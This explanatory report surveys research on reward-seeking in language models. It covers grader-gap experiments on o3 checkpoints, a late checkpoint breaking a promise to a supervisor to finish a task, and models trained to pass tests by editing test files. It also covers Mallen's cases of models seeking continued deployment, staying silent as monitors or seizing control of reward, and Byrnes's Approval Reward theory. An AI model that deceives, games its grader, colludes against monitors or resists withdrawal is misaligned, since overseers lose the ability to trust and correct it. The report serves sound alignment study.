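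Each model therefore learned two opposed preferences, and a second copy learned the reverse. The team's shorter account from July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of a feature when the grader wants it and the other party wants the opposite − rate of the same feature when the two preferences are swapped.

For example, a model might use comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs after learning that the grader wants them and users don't, and in 30 percent after learning the reverse. Its gap would be 50 points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

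A feature that is already very common can't become much more common, so the researchers also measured the gap in log-odds. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as a rise from 90 to 96 percent.

### How the gap grew while o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They chose coding habits that don't affect the quality of the work, such as using single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs. Covering three habits, all six pairs and both directions required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint.

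Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

The grader gap might grow only because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. If o3 had always slightly favored the grader and had no preference among the other authorities, better absorption would widen the grader gap and leave the other gaps near zero, so the flat gaps don't rule this explanation out. The researchers separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning helps later checkpoints recall the documents, and concluded that neither adequately explains the growth.

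This run mainly rewarded outcomes, so reward-seeking is not limited to models trained on approval. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards are its main cause, since working out what the grader wants is a good strategy under almost any reward. They did not train a matching model on approval, so their results can't show whether approval would have produced more reward-seeking or less. They also studied only one training run.

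### Honesty that depends on the grader

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding habits. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the work without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing by any means and leaders who demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders demanded finishing by any means. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

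| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the checkpoints is also large in log-odds, at about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The documents did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it had broken its promise about as often before the researchers trained it on them, as if it already expected a reward for finishing. But they could make it honest, and did so even when they described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only the copy trained on those documents would have seen a model that nearly always kept its word and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

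In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that its answers usually earn credit when the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

The early and late checkpoints also differed in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Both tasks resemble the situations in the documents, which described agents choosing between finishing a task and admitting failure. The results therefore show that the model applied its new beliefs in familiar circumstances, but they are weaker evidence of how it would behave in long, complicated work.

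### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what o3 aims at, so the researchers also tested their method on models whose likely aims they could infer from training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on short Python problems. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15.

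The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. The smaller change in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to reward hack. The documents may also have been less relevant to Kimi because they were about OpenAI's graders.

Before testing Redwood's models, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The method correctly identified the first two aims in all four sets of tasks. The version trained to please users favored users on short Python problems but slightly favored the grader in the other three sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. But this version is the closest of the three to a model trained on users'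 approval, so the method has the least support for that kind of model.

Approval training also blurs the contrast the method depends on, between what users want and what the grader rewards. When the reward comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, the users are part of the grader, and a model may not make sense of documents that separate the two. The documents might work better if they contrasted what earns a high rating with what users still find valuable a month later.

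Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for this method. On tests designed to tempt them, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Models can also represent a grader internally without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Awareness doesn't establish reward-seeking, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

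### What a model might want from training

The definition of reward-seeking covers any model that tracks its grader, whatever its reason. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that the reason matters, because models with different aims can look alike in training and still pose different risks. Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that aims to have training select it, or at something that leads closely to selection, such as reward. The main examples are models that want

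- reward on the episode, meaning the reward shared by all the actions in a task
- return on the action, meaning only the reward that training credits to the current action
- continued deployment, meaning that the company keeps using the model, even if this costs it some reward.

Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a task, and training credits it to every action. A model that wants reward for the whole episode then behaves the same as one that wants only the reward credited to its current action. Under MONA the two can behave differently, because each action gets its own approval. Mallen suggests that a model that cares only about its current action might be safer, since it could hardly seize power in a single action. He finds this only partly reassuring, because the model might coordinate across several actions to take control of the reward and share the benefit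 among them.

Developers might distinguish some of these aims with an "honest test", in which they offer the model full control over its training inside an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A model that wants reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects to be withdrawn from deployment afterward. A model that wants continued deployment should decline. But a model that wants reward might also decline if it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did, so accepting is much stronger evidence of the model's aim than declining.

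A model's aims also matter when a company uses one copy of it to monitor another. A copy that wants its own reward gains by reporting misconduct, at least while people can recognize the misconduct and reward the report. A copy that wants continued deployment may stay silent, because a report could lead the company to withdraw the model behind both copies.

Mallen worries most about what happens after developers find a reward-seeker. They could keep training it until it passes every test, but this might produce a model that hides its reward-seeking or one that seeks deployment. Their other choices are to use a model they know is misaligned or to fall behind competitors.

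Two briefer examples in *Fitness-Seekers* are closer to approval training. One is a model that wants everything to look good to its developers so that they never find a reason to change it. The other thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has wrongly learned that people want whatever earns reward. This second model might behave better if convinced that users want something else. The contrastive documents do that, so it could have a small grader gap even though it acts like a reward-seeker in ordinary use.

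Mallen also describes models whose goal is to score higher than other attempts at the same question. GRPO compares such attempts, so it would favor sabotage if one attempt could lower another's reward, which might happen if agents share a computer or files.

These are idealized cases, and Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives. The argument shows that ordinary training would not distinguish among these aims, but not how often training produces each one.

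### Whether a model ever believes that nobody is judging

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader's preferences, but not whether they believed a grader was present, so the results don't show how a reward-seeker acts when it thinks its work won't be graded. The researchers warn that without a grader, nothing would tie a reward-seeker's behavior to what its developers intended.

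It is uncertain how an approval-trained model will behave when nobody is judging, partly because it may never fully accept that it is unobserved. Mallen contrasts models that always act as if they were in training with models that weigh the chance that they are. Suppose a model assigns a 5 percent chance to its work being graded. If it always acts as if it were in training, it works as carefully as ever. If it weighs the chance, its desire for reward has a twentieth of its usual influence, and its other motives largely decide what it does. A model with some goodwill might then do better work than it did for the grader, but even a weak desire for lasting power could become dangerous.

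Training could teach a model to always assume it is being graded, since a model that wrongly thinks it is unobserved may slack off and lose reward. But training can have this effect only if some of its tasks look as unobserved as real use does. A reward-seeker could therefore behave well in private because it is never sure that nobody is judging. That might be enough for the translator's last 15 pages, but it would be a poor reason to trust a model with work that people can't check at all.

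### Why people keep rules in private

People also learn from approval, yet many follow rules when nobody is watching. To explain this, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that the brain has an innate source of reward that makes it pleasant when other people, especially friends and people one admires, seem pleased with what one is doing. He calls this hypothesized human drive Approval Reward; the capital letters distinguish it from approval reward, the training method.

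According to Byrnes, the drive leads people to follow rules in private because it responds to imagined reactions as well as real ones. A child whose friends admire honesty enjoys their reaction when she tells the truth. Later, when she is alone and thinks of herself as honest, she feels some of the same pleasure, which people call pride. Being dishonest in secret would mean thinking of herself in a way her friends would dislike. The same drive makes people seek status, take credit, avoid blame and punish those who break the rules.

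Byrnes doesn't expect an ordinary training reward to have this effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", not pride. That reward depends on the robot's visible behavior, while Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking.

Suppose breaking a rule gains 2 points and getting caught loses 10. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the robot gains 2 − 1 = 1 point on average by breaking the rule. A person who also feels 3 points of shame at the thought of breaking it would average −2, so they follow the rule. If the chance of getting caught falls to zero, the robot gains 2 points by breaking the rule, but the person would still lose 1 point, so they still follow it.

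Training on an overseer's approval is more like the robot's button, because the overseer rates the model's output. Written reasoning is also output, so penalizing a model for it is different from rewarding thoughts directly. In Google's small training run, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them after training put pressure on its reasoning.

Approval Reward also helps people with long projects. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car can start enjoying telling friends about the plan, or imagining their reaction, on the first day. MONA similarly rewards each step as the agent takes it.

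*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* explains private rule-following differently, through a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning the rules of one's surroundings, following them and punishing people who break them. If this system works independently of the desire for admiration, an AI with a drive like Approval Reward might want admiration without internalizing anyone's rules.

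### Prestige and dominance

Approval Reward makes people want prestige, the status others give to someone they like or admire, rather than dominance, which rests on fear or force. A reader asked Byrnes why sociopaths, who on this theory have little Approval Reward, often still seek both. Byrnes replied that the desire for dominance comes mainly from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. Their desire for prestige should be weak, although they may pursue it as a means to something else.

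If Byrnes is right, an AI with no desire for admiration would not necessarily be submissive. It might seek dominance for some other reason, or end up dominant without seeking it, as some agents in Chicken Coop did.

An AI that wants approval has no reason to threaten people unless threats improve its ratings. But if it wants approval only as a means to something else, it may stop being pleasant once the people it was pleasing can no longer help it. An evaluator who watches it only while their opinion matters could not tell whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means.

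### Why the drive might fail in a very capable AI

Byrnes thinks language models already show some behavior typical of Approval Reward, because they learned to imitate people who have it. Others argue that this behavior is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side in that dispute, having written in 2025 that language models would not lead to human-level general AI.

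Byrnes expects agents that learn mainly by reinforcement to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Researchers nearly always reward agents for behavior and its results, not for thoughts, and they haven't worked out exactly how the human drive operates. An AI also doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people, so the same drive might develop differently. Competition could discourage companies from adding it even if they knew how.

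The drive could also cause problems because, besides pride in what one is doing now, it produces a desire to impress real people in the future. A very capable planner could pursue that goal by deceiving people, or by changing what they admire, if that were easier than earning their admiration. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from removing the goal. When a reader asked whether an advanced AI might fool people or tamper with its own sense of approval, Byrnes expressed "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in such an AI, but had no proof that it would fail.

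Society may also depend on most of its members having the drive. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself, which allows them to catch and punish most of the rest. If AIs without this motivation became numerous and powerful, institutions that rely on it could stop working.

### What readers objected to

Several readers challenged the theory in comments on the essay. One reported replacing the people whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their choosing. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is one person's account, but it shows how the drive for approval could stop depending on other people's standards. An AI able to edit itself might make the same kind of change more thoroughly.

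Another reader pointed out that approval motivates people only when they value the person giving it. An AI could strongly desire approval and still dismiss human opinions, perhaps because it cares only about what other AIs think. Designers would therefore have to specify whose approval counts, as well as create the desire for it.

A third objection is that the idea is too flexible. If pride can explain why one person saves for a car, it could also explain why another spends the money to impress friends. This is a fair criticism of the everyday examples, but Byrnes's account makes the testable prediction that an AI agent rewarded only for visible behavior will follow rules less as its chance of getting caught falls.

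One commenter argued that RLHF, the standard way to train chatbots on human ratings, is already almost pure Approval Reward training, and that too much of it leads to sycophancy. The commenter overlooked Byrnes's distinction, since the ratings apply to answers and not to thoughts. The commenter's stronger point was that a language model first learns from human writing, which is full of people who care what others think of them, but later reinforcement learning doesn't automatically preserve that motivation. The growth of o3's grader gap fits this warning, although it doesn't show that o3 had anything like pride to begin with.

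### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different behavior in some situations. The predictions below follow from the definitions, and a real model with mixed motives would probably behave less consistently.

| What the model aims at | The grader starts to reward a shortcut that users don't want | People the model admires change their standards, but nobody will check its work | A credible offer of maximum reward, followed by withdrawal from use |
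|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | avoids the shortcut | does what works best | declines |
| The overseer's standards, already absorbed | avoids it if the standards forbid it | keeps the old standards | declines if the standards forbid it |
| Admiration | avoids it if admired people would disapprove | adopts the new standards | declines if admired people would disapprove |
| Reward on the episode | takes it | ignores the change | accepts |
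| Continued deployment | takes it if this helps it stay in use | ignores the change | declines |

Most of the evidence concerns the changed grader. The late o3 checkpoint and the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b both tended to follow the grader, which counts against the idea that they aimed only to do good work. This behavior doesn't show whether they aimed for reward or continued deployment, since either aim could lead to the same choice.

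The experiments on approval training are harder to interpret. The chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback encouraged harmful behavior only in users who rated such encouragement highly. It may have been predicting what each user would reward, or it may have learned different responses to different kinds of users without predicting their ratings. Teaching it that those users had started to reward good advice would help separate these possibilities. If it was choosing advice based on predicted ratings, its advice should change at once, whereas a learned habit should persist until further training.

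The sources discussed here report no results for the other two situations. To study the unchecked case, researchers could train one copy of a model on approval and another on outcomes, with the same tasks and the same amount of training. They could then use documents to teach both copies that a certain kind of task is never graded, and measure the quality of their work on those tasks with a check not used in training. If quality fell more in the approval-trained copy, that would be direct evidence that approval had made good behavior more dependent on an audience.

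If quality did not fall, the model might still be acting as though someone were grading it. The researchers could test for this by also teaching the copies opposite beliefs about a harmless preference of the grader, for example telling some that it prefers single quotation marks and others that it prefers double. The preference would be new, so the models could not have picked up a habit of following it in their original training. A model that followed it even on tasks it believed to be ungraded would still be seeking the grader's approval.
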